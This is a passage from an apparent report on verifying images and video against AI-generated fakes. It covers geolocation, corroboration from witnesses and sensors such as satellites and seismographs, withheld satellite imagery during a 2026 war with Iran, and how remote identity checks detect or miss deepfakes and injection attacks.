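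Investigators can reply that geolocation was never meant to be used alone. The projectosint guide treats physical consistency, the state of the file, the context and independent documentation as separate layers, and warns that passing one does not validate the others. It also tells investigators to argue against their first impression. If a clip looks real, they should look for other evidence the event would have left.

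This is good practice, but the Evin case shows a gap in it. Plenty of other evidence confirmed that Israel had bombed the prison. The fake added a clean hit on the gate, with no victims in sight. Iranian authorities say the real attack killed 80 people, and Alimardani and Gregory list visiting relatives, commuters and nearby residents among the casualties. The evidence for the bombing made the clip more credible, although none of it confirmed what the clip showed. An investigator therefore has to find support for the detail that makes a clip worth publishing.

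The value of a match also depends on what the forger started with. Suppose investigators can match 80% of real clips to the claimed place, but only 5% of fakes. A match then multiplies the odds that a clip is real by 16. If the forger builds every fake on real footage of the claimed place, investigators will match about 80% of those as well, and a match will no longer change the odds. A mismatch disproves the claimed location in both cases, which is why the method remains effective against false captions.

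### Whether generators can copy a real place

In 2025, WITNESS's staff judged that generators could not yet copy real places reliably. That judgment is still fair in 2026 for models given only a place name. In *GeoFidelity-Bench*, Tan (2026) asked six image generators for pictures of 112 named street blocks in 25 cities. Software then compared each picture with real photographs of the right block and of up to four others, including two in the same city, and chose the closest match.

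Genuine photographs matched the right block 86% of the time, but generated ones matched it only 40% of the time. Guessing among the five options would score 20%. On average, the generated pictures resembled another block in the same city almost exactly as much as the right one. Adding GPS coordinates to the request barely helped. The six models are older and freely downloadable, so the best current generators may do better, especially on famous streets.

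A forger can match a real place much more closely by giving the generator pictures of it. *CityRAG* (Chou, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from researchers at Google, Cornell and Stanford that generates several minutes of video of real streets. The user supplies a starting picture and a route. The system retrieves Street View images along the route to draw the buildings and roads, and takes the weather, light and traffic from the starting picture.

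Chou and colleagues taught the model the difference by training it on pairs of Street View journeys along the same street at different times. Only what appeared in both was likely to be permanent. They tested the model on streets that were not in the training data, including some in two cities the data did not cover at all. Its camera positions were off by an average of 2.5% of the route's length. It scored 0.61 on a measure of how well the buildings and other fixed features matched the real street, where 1 is a perfect match. The best competing system scored 0.37.

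CityRAG could probably produce a clip that passes a quick comparison with Street View, but an investigator who counted windows would be more likely to detect it. Its videos scored poorly when compared pixel by pixel with the real street. Chou and colleagues attribute this partly to small camera shifts and partly to the model inventing plausible structures. They did not test whether investigators could expose the videos. They built the system on a freely available video model, but it also depends on a large Street View collection that Google gave them permission to use.

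Errors in lettering have also exposed fakes. In June 2025 a fake video of ruined high-rises in Tel Aviv included a recognisable copy of a real government tower, but Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) found that the name at the top of the copy did not match photographs of the real building.

For a short time in 2026, anyone could make such pictures with a consumer product. *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) announced a tool that generated images of any location from Google Earth's satellite, aerial and 3D data. Google suggested using it to picture a community garden or a city's past. According to Fortune's *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (2026), users almost immediately made fake disasters and military bases at real places. Google had added watermarks and kept the generated images separate from its real imagery.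 Investigators were alarmed because they use Google Earth as a reference for checking other pictures, according to Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

The simplest method is to film a real street and add something to it. Since June 2026, Russian sources have used this method to claim that Russian troops have captured Ukrainian settlements when they have not. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), from the American think tank the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), reports at least 35 suspected cases between 1 June and 30 August. A typical video shows footage of the settlement with AI-generated soldiers raising a Russian flag. Detection software flagged at least 10 of the videos with high confidence.

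Since at least September 2025, Russian troops had been slipping into contested areas to raise real flags, knowing that analysts map the front line from geolocated footage. With AI, these flag-raisings can be faked without sending troops. Some of the bloggers who posted the altered videos included maps or reference points to help viewers locate the scene. ISW found the geolocations accurate, since the footage often does show the settlement, and concluded that matching footage to a map is not a viable way to judge whether the scene is authentic.

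Investigators can still catch many of these fakes by examining what the forgers added. In one video an improbably large soldier suddenly vanished, and in another a flag melted into a roof. The forgers try to hide such errors by panning, zooming and cutting so that the soldiers are visible only briefly. They also mix altered scenes with genuine ones. ISW says the fakes are getting better at evading detection software, although visible errors remain common.

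A fake built on an old picture may also contain details that were out of date when the event supposedly happened, like the bare shrubs at Evin. Digital Journal reports that in the fake satellite image of a destroyed radar in Qatar, which really showed a base in Bahrain, a row of cars was parked in exactly the same positions as in the Google Earth image from the previous year. Street View pictures can be years old, so a video generated from them may show a shop that has since closed. To find such mistakes, an investigator needs a more recent picture than the forger had, preferably one that nobody has published.

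Matching a video to a place and a time doesn't expose a fake if the forger's reference footage is new. ISW thinks that Russian sources probably film frontline settlements specifically to give AI models footage to work from. The leaves, shadows and damage in the fake can then all be correct for the day. Unless the soldiers added by AI contain a visible error, investigators need evidence from outside the video about who holds the settlement.

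## Confirmation from other witnesses and independent sensors

A forger who adds soldiers to footage of a village controls the video, but not what neighbours record on their phones or what a satellite photographs the next morning. These records can contradict even a flawless fake. But evidence that an event happened doesn't prove that a particular video of it is authentic, as with the Evin prison video.

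### Two cameras, one explosion

If two people film the same explosion, their clips must fit together in time and space. Platforms strip the phones' timestamps from most uploads, so verifiers align the clips using something that both cameras recorded. *RocSync* (2025) describes sound as one of the oldest and simplest choices. Software slides one soundtrack along the other until they fit best, or matches a distinct peak such as a bang. This works in the dark and with cameras that face different ways, but both microphones must be near enough to pick up the same sounds. *Phase-DGS* (2026) points out that the travel time of sound also causes errors over a large area. Matching a flash instead avoids this problem, because light crosses a kilometre in about three millionths of a second.

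The delay between flash and bang also gives each camera's distance from the blast. The calculation depends on temperature, because sound travels at about 331 metres a second at 0°C and 343 at 20°C. *Explosion Distance Estimator*, a free program on PyPI, therefore looks up the temperature first.

Suppose a second clip of the street explosion turns up. In the original, the bang comes 2 seconds after the flash, so at 340 metres a second the camera was 680 metres away. In the new clip the delay is half a second, which implies a distance of 170 metres. The verifier then uses the buildings in each picture to work out where the cameras stood. If this places the second camera 400 metres from the blast, the bang should have come almost 1.2 seconds after the flash. The sound is therefore about 0.7 seconds too early, or 20 frames of ordinary video. A mistake of 20 degrees in the air temperature would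 explain only one frame. Either someone has shifted the sound, the verifier has misplaced the camera, or the clips show different explosions.

Two explosions in different places allow a test that needs no flash. Suppose the second goes off 3 seconds after the first. A camera that is d₁ metres from the first and d₂ from the second records a gap of

3 + (d₂ − d₁) / c

seconds between the bangs. If the original camera is 680 metres from the first explosion and 340 from the second, it hears them 2 seconds apart. If the other camera is 170 metres from the first and 510 from the second, it hears them 4 seconds apart. A forger who gives both clips the same soundtrack will fail this test.

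The sound of gunfire can also show how far away the shooter was. A supersonic bullet makes a crack as it passes, and the bang from the muzzle arrives later at the speed of sound. If the bullet averages 800 metres a second and passes close to the microphone, a gap of half a second means the shooter was about 300 metres away. *Shooter Localization Using Social Media Videos* (2019) presents a system that puts several phone videos on one timeline, measures this gap in each and maps where the shooter could have been. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where the team worked, the system also estimates each camera's position from its footage, and uses the sound of the gun to estimate its type and therefore the bullet's speed. If three clips place the shooter at the same window and a fourth indicates a different street, investigators need to explain why the fourth differs.

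Software can align silent footage by its movement. *VisualSync* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies the line rule, which developers have used to train video generators, to footage from two cameras. A moving car fits the rule only if both frames show the same instant, so the software shifts one video until the moving points fall on their lines. Liu and colleagues report millisecond accuracy. They had concerts and sports matches in mind, but a verifier could use the method as a test. If no shift makes the points fit, the clips probably show different events, unless the software has lost track of the points.

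A forger who makes both clips can do this arithmetic in advance, so agreement between them is weak evidence if they came from the same anonymous account.

### People who were there

A verifier can ask a named witness questions that nobody has prepared for. The verifier can request the original file and the pictures taken just before and after it, or ask what stood behind the camera and compare the answer with a map. But the witness usually controls this material, and the public sees only the few sentences a newsroom prints. Honest witnesses also make mistakes, as nearly half did in the line-up experiment described earlier.

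In some places witnesses can't speak safely. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that during this year's war with Iran, Gulf governments detained dozens of people to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. Iran had imposed a near-total communications blackout on its own population.

Witnesses are easy to invent. The network behind the Evin video had its fake accounts say they had heard the blasts. Getting a fake into a source that newsrooms already trust is more effective. In March 2026 journalists became suspicious of several pictures from Iran supplied by an agency called SalamPix. Media companies then searched their own pages and found many AI-generated images from the agency, and DW admitted that it had been fooled too. Three news sites that ran the same picture from the agency therefore counted as one source.

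### What instruments record

Instruments don't depend on anyone's memory or courage, and many run all the time. The table gives typical figures.

| Channel | What it records | Detail | Usual delay | Who controls it | Can the public get the original data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet's daily satellites | Visible and infrared light | About 3 m per pixel | Hours | A US company under a US licence | Paying customers can |
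| High-resolution satellites (Vantor, Airbus) | Visible and infrared light | About 30 cm per pixel | Hours to days, if someone orders a picture | US and European companies | Paying customers can |
| Sentinel-2 | Visible and infrared light | 10 m per pixel at best; a pass every few days | Hours, up to a day | European Union | Yes, free |
| Sentinel-1 | Radar echoes, at night and through cloud | About 20 m | Hours, up to a day | European Union | Yes, free |
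| Thermal-anomaly data | Heat from fires | 375 m per pixel; several passes a day | About 3 hours | US government agencies | Yes, free |
| Seismographs | Ground movement | About 100 readings a second | Minutes | Governments and universities | Often, free |
| Flight tracking | Positions that aircraft broadcast | About 2 reports a second | Seconds | Crews control the signal; companies and volunteers run the receivers | Partly |
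| Ship tracking | Positions that ships broadcast | Every 2 to 10 seconds when moving | Seconds to hours | Crews control the signal; companies and states run the receivers | Partly |

Pixel size determines what a satellite can confirm. A warehouse 30 metres square covers 10,000 pixels in an image with 30-centimetre pixels and nine in a Sentinel-2 image. Nine pixels can show that the warehouse is gone, but not what destroyed it or whether there is a burnt-out car beside it.

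Sentinel-1 satellites send out their own radar pulses, so they can image the ground through clouds and smoke. An intact building returns much the same echo on every pass, but the echo changes if the building collapses. Bellingcat used a tool that detects these changes to map probable damage across Iran and the Gulf. The tool can't distinguish missile damage from demolition, and it misses small damage.

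Thermal sensors on satellites can detect a fire that is burning as they pass over, but they usually miss an explosion that is over in seconds. Suppose, using invented figures, that they detect 60% of real fires of a certain size, and that when a reported fire is fake, they show a hot spot there by coincidence 1% of the time. A hot spot then multiplies the odds that the fire is real by 60. The absence of one divides the odds by only about 2.5, because the sensors miss 40% of real fires. At a refinery that burns off gas every night, a hot spot is almost no evidence of a reported fire, because the sensors would probably show one anyway.

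Seismographs can time a large blast to the second. The waves travel through rock at about 6 kilometres a second, and their arrival times at several stations also show where the blast happened. But an explosion in the open air puts little of its energy into the ground. The 2020 explosion that wrecked Beirut's port registered as magnitude 3.3, the size of a minor earthquake. In a busy city, traffic vibration may hide the signal from a single missile strike, so the lack of a signal doesn't prove that a clip of a strike is fake.

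Aircraft and ships report their own positions, so the reports are reliable only if the crews are honest and the navigation signals they receive are accurate. Military aircraft often stop broadcasting, and jamming can make a satellite-navigation receiver report the wrong place. Comparing when an aircraft's signal reached several ground stations can reveal a false position, much as the clips of the explosion were compared by sound. Columbia Journalism Review notes that ships smuggling stolen grain often hide or fake their positions, and that Bellingcat tracked them with Planet's satellite images. Radar also helps, because it can detect a steel hull regardless of what the crew transmits.

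Sensor data is most useful to investigators when they combine it with footage. To study Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran, the journalist Chris Osieck and colleagues modelled the wind and the smoke plumes with data from weather and environmental satellites. They then combined the results with social media videos whose camera positions they had worked out, so a forger would have needed to know which way the smoke blew that day.

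Independent data can even make a hostile source useful. In May 2026 the *Washington Post* used satellite pictures that Iranian state-affiliated media had published as proof of damage to American bases. Iran had an obvious motive to exaggerate. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, recounts that the reporters located 128 of the pictures and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images. The reporters also compared the pictures with older, sharper Planet images. The pictures appeared to be legitimate, and the reporters found ten more damaged structures that Iran had not shown. In all, they counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites.

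This is strong evidence that the damage was real, since Iran doesn't control Sentinel-2. It is weaker evidence for small details, because Sentinel-2's pixels are 10 metres wide and an edit to a few metres of a genuine picture would be hard to detect. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told Columbia Journalism Review that the team could have been fully confident in the pictures if it had had recent Planet images.

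### When the pictures stop

The *Post* had to rely on Iran's pictures because American companies had stopped supplying theirs. One of them, Planet, operates more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land every day. On 6 March, a week into the war, it began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported that Planet lengthened the delay to two weeks on 10 March. On 4 April, according to Shakil (2026), Planet told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely, and that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same.

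The government did not have to give an order. American operators need a federal licence, and its terms let officials make a company withhold images for national security, a power called "shutter control". Officials have never formally used it, but the government is also these companies' largest customer, so a voluntary request is hard to refuse. Vantor, Planet's main American competitor, says it received no explicit request and was following its own policy.

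The official reason was that Iran might use the pictures to choose targets. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay would have solved that problem and that the indefinite one was harder to justify. In Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), Kevin O'Connell, who used to run the US Office of Space Commerce, objected that foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. So Iran could still get pictures, while journalists and aid groups lost theirs. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East service, but in late November Militarnyi described the restoration as partial.

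Free public data has limits as well. In July the EU agreed to an American request to hold back Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for 24 hours over part of the Gulf of Oman. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images' release* (2026) described the zone as the Gulf region where strikes were taking place. The coordinates in the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) enclose a much smaller area, roughly 100,000 square kilometres of sea east of Oman, so the delay affected images of ships rather than of cities and bases. Two weeks later the Council declared the decision's publication void in *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), but did not say whether the delay had ended.

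A day is much longer than the usual wait for Sentinel-1 data, which averaged less than three hours during most of 2023, according to Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data*. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told Columbia Journalism Review that independent images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still arguing about what happened. His example was the strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 175 people. Reporters couldn't reach the site, and early Planet images were central to documenting the damage.

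Fakes quickly fill such gaps. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* cites a *New York Times* count of more than 110 AI-generated pictures and videos in the war's first two weeks. Planet's delays began only in the second week, so they can't explain all of these fakes.

### Maduro's capture

The clearest case of fakes filling a gap came two months earlier. On 3 January 2026 Donald Trump announced that American forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. No bystander had filmed Maduro in custody, and the US government released no picture for several hours. A photograph soon appeared showing Maduro between two agents of the Drug Enforcement Administration, with a small aircraft behind them. It looked like a photo of a television screen with a news ticker.

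EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes how fact-checkers found a cleaner copy of a photo and detected the watermark from Google's AI tools. They found the same watermark in every picture of a slideshow showing Maduro on an airfield. EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch* adds that the guards' uniform patches matched no known unit. The network published its findings hours before the real photograph came out.

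By then the fakes had spread widely. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, in *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes*, found that one Spanish post of the arrest picture had 2.6 million views. Portugal's Chega party and a Polish member of the European Parliament also shared the picture. Another picture, which showed Maduro in white pyjamas aboard a military plane with two rows of passenger windows, had more than 4.6 million views.

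The photograph Trump finally posted showed Maduro in a grey tracksuit, eye shields and ear defenders. Anyone who judged by the number of matching pictures would have rejected it, because the fakes outnumbered it and some were copies of each other. Tal Hagin, who lectures on media literacy, warned Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who have seen Maduro in custody in five different outfits may decide that every picture is fake.

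The same weekend, posts claimed that American forces had bombed the mausoleum of Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, and Colombia's president repeated the claim. The picture of the ruins was an altered photograph from 2013. The Hugo Chávez Foundation answered with a video showing the building intact and a phone displaying Sunday's date. The date, like any timestamp, proves little. The foundation's denial is much better evidence, because an organisation devoted to Chávez had strong reason to publicise an American attack on his tomb.

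### Forged satellite images and edited maps

Many people trust satellite images because satellites are complicated, but a forger needs only an image editor to fake one. Forgers usually copy a real view from Google Earth and add damage. They did this with the supposed Qatar radar described earlier, which was really a base in Bahrain. DW noted that Iran had also attacked the Bahrain base. Satellite images from Planet and Airbus showed the real damage.

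Another fake showed the Qatar radar itself. ASL19's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* compared the fake with a real satellite image. The fake antenna was a solid octagon on bare ground, while the real one has circular panels in an octagonal frame and stands on a large building. The real radar had also been hit.

Some forgers also impersonate the provider. MizarVision is a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images and publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat. In January 2026 someone set up an account in its name on X and used its logo on pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar. In one picture, several plumes of smoke had developed to almost exactly the same stage, because the forger had copied a single plume. Google Earth showed the same oil tanks with no smoke. Users looking for independent confirmation from a satellite company could have mistaken this account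 for it.

The reliable defence is to get the image from the provider's own archive. Anyone can add a logo to an image and post it on X, but a forger would have to break into Airbus's systems to put a fake in its catalogue. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image. This defence fails when the provider has stopped selling.

The satellite images on a map can themselves be altered. In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Yandex Maps, a Russian service, had hidden a military site near St Petersburg under squares of copied forest. Strick (2026), in *Satellite Imagery, manipulation and account transparency*, compared the area with Google Earth and with Esri's archive of older map images, which showed buildings and paved ground where Yandex had trees. The repeated squares made this edit easy to notice, but Strick warns that a less repetitive one, such as an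 AI could make, might go unnoticed without a second provider's images for comparison.

Trusting whatever most map providers show would be a mistake. Strick also looked at a military area in Seoul that the South Korean service Naver had covered with copied trees and Google Earth had blurred. Only Esri showed the buildings and roads. Map services often license pictures from the same satellite company, so two of them may be showing the same image. A comparison adds evidence only if the pictures came from different satellites or different dates.

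Purchased images can be altered too. In 2013 Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, bought an aerial photograph of Volkel, a Dutch air base, and found that someone had replaced a weapons storage area with trees, fields and invented roads.

### The Al-Ahli hospital explosion

Even genuine recordings may not answer the question people care about. On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion hit the grounds of the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, reportedly killing hundreds of people. Bystanders filmed the fire, the burnt cars and the crater, but none of their videos showed who had caused the explosion.

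Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes* reports that the *New York Times*, CNN and others first cited Gaza's health ministry, which blamed an Israeli strike. Specialist teams then studied the footage, and some of their findings contradicted each other. Several teams published errors or reached no conclusion, and corrections and editors' notes followed.

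Much of the argument concerned live television footage of a light that climbed over Gaza and burst shortly before the explosion. Several investigators took it for a Palestinian rocket breaking up above the hospital. The *New York Times* later compared the footage with video from other cameras and concluded that the object had come from Israel, had burst about two miles away and had probably not caused the explosion. A single camera shows a light's direction but not its distance, so an object that seems to be above a building may be far behind it. A second camera makes it possible to locate the object, because the two lines of sight cross at one place.

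That finding ruled out one piece of evidence without identifying the cause. Human Rights Watch concluded in November 2023 that the most likely cause was a misfired rocket of a kind Palestinian armed groups use, but it lacked access to the site and called for a full investigation. Other groups, including Forensic Architecture, have challenged Israel's account. Fragments of the weapon might have settled the matter, and radar tracks of rockets in flight might have helped, but Hamas controlled the site and the radars belonged to Israel. Commercial satellites could show that the car park had burned, but nobody disputed that.

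This failure had nothing to do with synthetic media. Better provenance would have confirmed who filmed each clip and when, but investigators would still have disagreed about the cause.

### What a forger can now supply

Faking a second camera angle used to require staging or animating the whole scene again. SyncVid, described earlier, is one of several systems that now generate extra views from one video. *Beyond Inpainting* (2026) refilms a clip along a new camera path. Its developers trained it on 8,000 computer-rendered videos because real footage from several cameras at once is costly to collect. *UniView* (2026) makes videos from several fixed positions, like a set of security cameras. It first generates the opening moment as seen from each position, then animates each view by following a moving three-dimensional model built from the original video.

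Generated views can still conflict. *Momentum* (2026), which generates scenes for groups of virtual cameras, notes that when groups are generated separately, objects can be duplicated in one view or missing from another. It addresses this by guiding each group with a neighbouring group's video. Verifiers can look for the same errors by counting the cars and people in each clip. They should pay most attention to surfaces that the original camera couldn't see. If a van faces that camera, the system has to invent its back doors, and a real third clip may show different ones.

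A forger working alone can now fake a second clip, a few witnesses, a satellite picture and an account for the satellite's operator. False ship and aircraft positions take more effort, but a crew can transmit them, and someone with a suitable radio or access to a volunteer's receiver may be able to add them to a public tracking site.

Thermal and seismic records are much harder to fake. A forger would have to break into several institutions' systems to add a false blast, or set off a real explosion large enough for the instruments to detect. Governments have more control over such evidence because they own some of the instruments and can pressure the companies that own others. During the war with Iran, the US government was both a combatant and the party most able to withhold American satellite pictures.

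Forgers can copy from public records once they appear, so the time of posting matters here too. A forger can use thermal data from last night's fire to choose the location for a fake clip posted the next morning, but that data wasn't available ten minutes after the blast.

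## Checking that a live person is present

A forger who posts a clip of an explosion can prepare for days and discard failed attempts. In a video call or an online identity check, the verifier can ask the person to do something that nobody could have recorded in advance, such as turn left and then cover one eye, which gives an attacker only seconds to respond. But the response usually reaches the verifier through a phone or computer that the attacker controls.

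### The steps of a remote identity check

When someone opens a bank account from home, the bank's app usually goes through five steps:

1. The customer photographs an identity document, and software looks for signs of forgery.
2. The customer takes a selfie or a short video.
3. Face-matching software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document.
4. A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera.
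5. The app collects evidence about the device, such as whether someone has modified its software.

One fake can pass several of these steps. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes an attacker who makes a live deepfake from a picture of the victim. The deepfake matches the portrait on the document because both show the victim's face. It can also pass the liveness check because it follows the movements of a real person.

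The photograph of the document and the selfie also arrive through the same device, so they are not independent channels. The chip in a modern passport provides better evidence because it stores a portrait digitally signed by the issuing state, but reading the chip doesn't show who is holding the phone.

In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested the main steps separately in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). The document check had the worst results. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, only one of seven systems met the target for rejecting forgeries, and a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents.

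Face matching did much better. But Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the typical system wrongly matched two people about 11 times as often when they were demographically similar as when the testers paired them at random. A thief with many stolen documents can choose one whose owner is the same sex and a similar age.

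Honest customers have to pass every step too, so false alarms add up, as they do when a newsroom requires a clip to pass several checks.

### Passive and active tests

Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of liveness test in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. Passive tests analyse a picture or video the app has already captured. Active tests require the person to do something, such as blink or move their head.

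Many passive tests check texture. A printed photograph has ink dots and paper grain, and a screen has a grid of pixels that can produce wavy patterns when a camera films it. Other tests check for depth. Suppose a person's nose is 40 cm from the phone and their ears are 50 cm away. The nose then appears 1.25 times (50/40) as large relative to the ears as it would from far away. If the phone moves 25 cm closer, the ratio rises to 1.67 (25/15). The proportions of a face in a flat photograph stay the same at any distance.

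An active test can also use the phone's screen, which flashes a random sequence of colours while software checks whether the face reflects them in the right order. With four colours and six flashes there are 4,096 possible sequences, so an old recording would rarely match by chance. This works like the coded room lighting described earlier, except that the verifier chooses the code only moments before using it. Sunlight can drown out the reflections, and an attacker whose software can relight a fake face quickly enough might pass.

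### Looking for a pulse

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin and changes its colour very slightly. Software can measure this in ordinary video, a technique called remote photoplethysmography. One common method, CHROM, averages the red, green and blue values over the face in each frame. It divides each by its average over the clip to get R, G and B, then calculates

X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

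S = X − αY

where α is the standard deviation of X divided by that of Y. Suppose that α is 1. If the room gets 1% brighter, R, G and B each rise by 0.01. X and Y then also rise by 0.01, and S doesn't change. But if extra blood absorbs some green light and lowers G by 0.001, X rises by 0.002, Y falls by 0.001 and S rises by 0.003. S therefore responds to the pulse while largely ignoring the lighting.

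High-quality face swaps keep the heartbeat of the person in the source video, according to research discussed in *Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race* (Schneier, 2025). Researchers had hoped that fake faces would have no pulse. The study's team filmed volunteers while measuring their heartbeats with an electrocardiogram, then swapped their faces. On average, the pulse in the fakes was within about two to three beats a minute of the volunteer's true heart rate, and unaltered video was only slightly more accurate.

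The same researchers proposed checking how blood flow varies across the face, since face swaps may not reproduce this pattern correctly. A detector based on the idea had an AUC of 0.87 in a preliminary experiment. Schneier replied that AI models would start mimicking the blood flow pattern too.

It is also doubtful that existing pulse detectors measure a pulse. In *Pulse or Provenance?*, Harraq (2026) tested them on fakes animated from a single photograph, which have no source video to supply a heartbeat. A simple classifier using S separated these fakes from real videos with an AUC of 0.998, but it did equally well when it measured the background instead of the face. Software designed to extract a pulse scored only 0.87.

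Shuffling the frames reduced the classifier's AUC to 0.52, so the classifier depended on how colours changed over time. The most useful changes were faster than four cycles a second, equivalent to 240 heartbeats a minute. When Harraq added an artificial pulse to the fakes, the classifier accepted 2.5% of them, compared with 2.0% without the pulse. The classifier was detecting a rapid flicker that generators add when they animate a still picture.

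That flicker can help catch some fakes, but it doesn't show that a person is alive. On face swaps, the specialised pulse extractor had an AUC of 0.51, which is close to guessing. The classifiers also depended heavily on where a video came from. Those trained on one collection labelled more than 99% of the real videos in another collection as fake.

### The two error rates

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, defines two error rates:

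- **The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER)** is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine.
- **The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER)** is the share of genuine attempts that the system rejects as attacks.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for bank accounts and 100 of them are attackers. A system with an APCER of 2% and a BPCER of 5% accepts two attackers and rejects 495 honest people. A pass multiplies the odds that an applicant is genuine by 95/2, or about 48. But among rejected applicants, honest people outnumber attackers by about five to one, so the bank needs another way to check them.

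Testers calculate the APCER separately for each kind of attack, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a system stops all 90 printed photographs but only five of ten masks, it accepts 5% of attacks overall. An attacker who knows about the weakness to masks will use one and succeed half the time.

### What independent tests found

An earlier US government test used 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system accepted 2% of attacks that used screens or printouts, but the worst accepted 88%. The active systems were hard to use, passing between 41% and 94% of genuine users. Their error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people.

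The 2025 rally assessed six active and 12 passive systems. The table shows three of the better ones. The figures come from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is calculated from them.

| System | Type | Genuine people rejected | Attacks accepted | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-P 9 | Passive | under 0.5% | 1.7% | about 59 |
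| PAD-A 5 | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% | about 29 |
| PAD-A 2 | Active | about 6% | 0% | very high, but unknown |

Three of the six active systems met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, but PAD-P 9 was the only passive system that did. Active tests therefore seem somewhat safer on average, but a good passive test can be more accurate and easier to use. PAD-P 9 took 2.3 seconds to process a sample, while a transaction with PAD-A 5 took 23 seconds.

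PAD-A 2's 0% result doesn't rule out a small failure rate, because the test included only a limited number of attacks.

Howard and colleagues showed how much results depend on lighting and on how the selfie is taken. They tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies of 634 volunteers, taken with three models of phone. The vendors had configured the systems to reject 1% of genuine people. Seven of the nine rejected less than 3% on every phone in office lighting, four did when volunteers took their own selfies with an automatic app, and only one did in near darkness.

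One system rejected no genuine users in office light. In near darkness it rejected 66% of those using an iPhone 14 and 4% of those using a Galaxy S22. The study did not measure how many attacks the systems accepted. A bank could reduce these rejections by making the test more lenient in poor light, but attackers could then turn off the lights to get the more lenient test.

### When the picture bypasses the camera

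All these results concern presentation attacks, in which the camera films the fake. Injection attacks bypass the camera. ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* describes two common methods, a virtual camera (software that a computer treats as a real camera) and a program that imitates a whole smartphone.

Encrypting the connection to the bank doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can insert the fake before the data is encrypted. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) explains that the attack can happen at the capture stage, on a device the bank has no reason to trust.

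No test of the video alone can prove that it came from a camera. Software receives a video as a list of numbers. If an attacker later feeds in the same numbers that a camera produced, but by another route, the test receives identical input and must give the same result. A better detector may find flaws in an injected deepfake, but finding no flaws doesn't show that the video came from a camera.

A random challenge makes an old recording useless, because the recording won't contain the right response. But software can still generate a response live and inject it.

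*Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) reports a small simulation with three cameras in which a deepfake passed a test for blinking and eye movement but failed a comparison with the noise pattern of the customer's camera. The comparison would stop a careless attacker, but not one who has copied the pattern from the customer's photographs.

Injection is also easier to repeat. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* says experts at the European Association for Biometrics (EAB) warn that attackers who can inject false data into a system can do so on a large scale, whereas presentation attacks are mostly manual. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 64%. Banks therefore need to limit repeated attempts as well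 as test each one.

### Evidence from the device

Device attestation gives the bank evidence about the phone itself. Many phones have a security chip containing a secret key that the owner can't read. The bank sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with a report on the phone's software. The bank can check that the signature comes from a chip the manufacturer recognises, and that nobody has modified the operating system or the bank's app. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.

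Attestation is a more independent channel than the picture, because the manufacturer, not the customer, controls the key. But it doesn't show that a real face is in front of the lens. An attacker can hold an unmodified phone up to a screen, so the app still has to test for texture and depth. Attestation can also fail if an attacker extracts the key or exploits a flaw in the phone that the attestation report doesn't reveal.

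Laptops and webcams are a bigger weakness. The EAB's experts say a camera's firmware, its built-in software, could also provide cryptographic attestation, much as some cameras sign their photographs. They don't expect regulators to require this soon, and many consumer cameras remain unprotected. A bank that accepts customers through a web browser may therefore get little reliable evidence about the camera.

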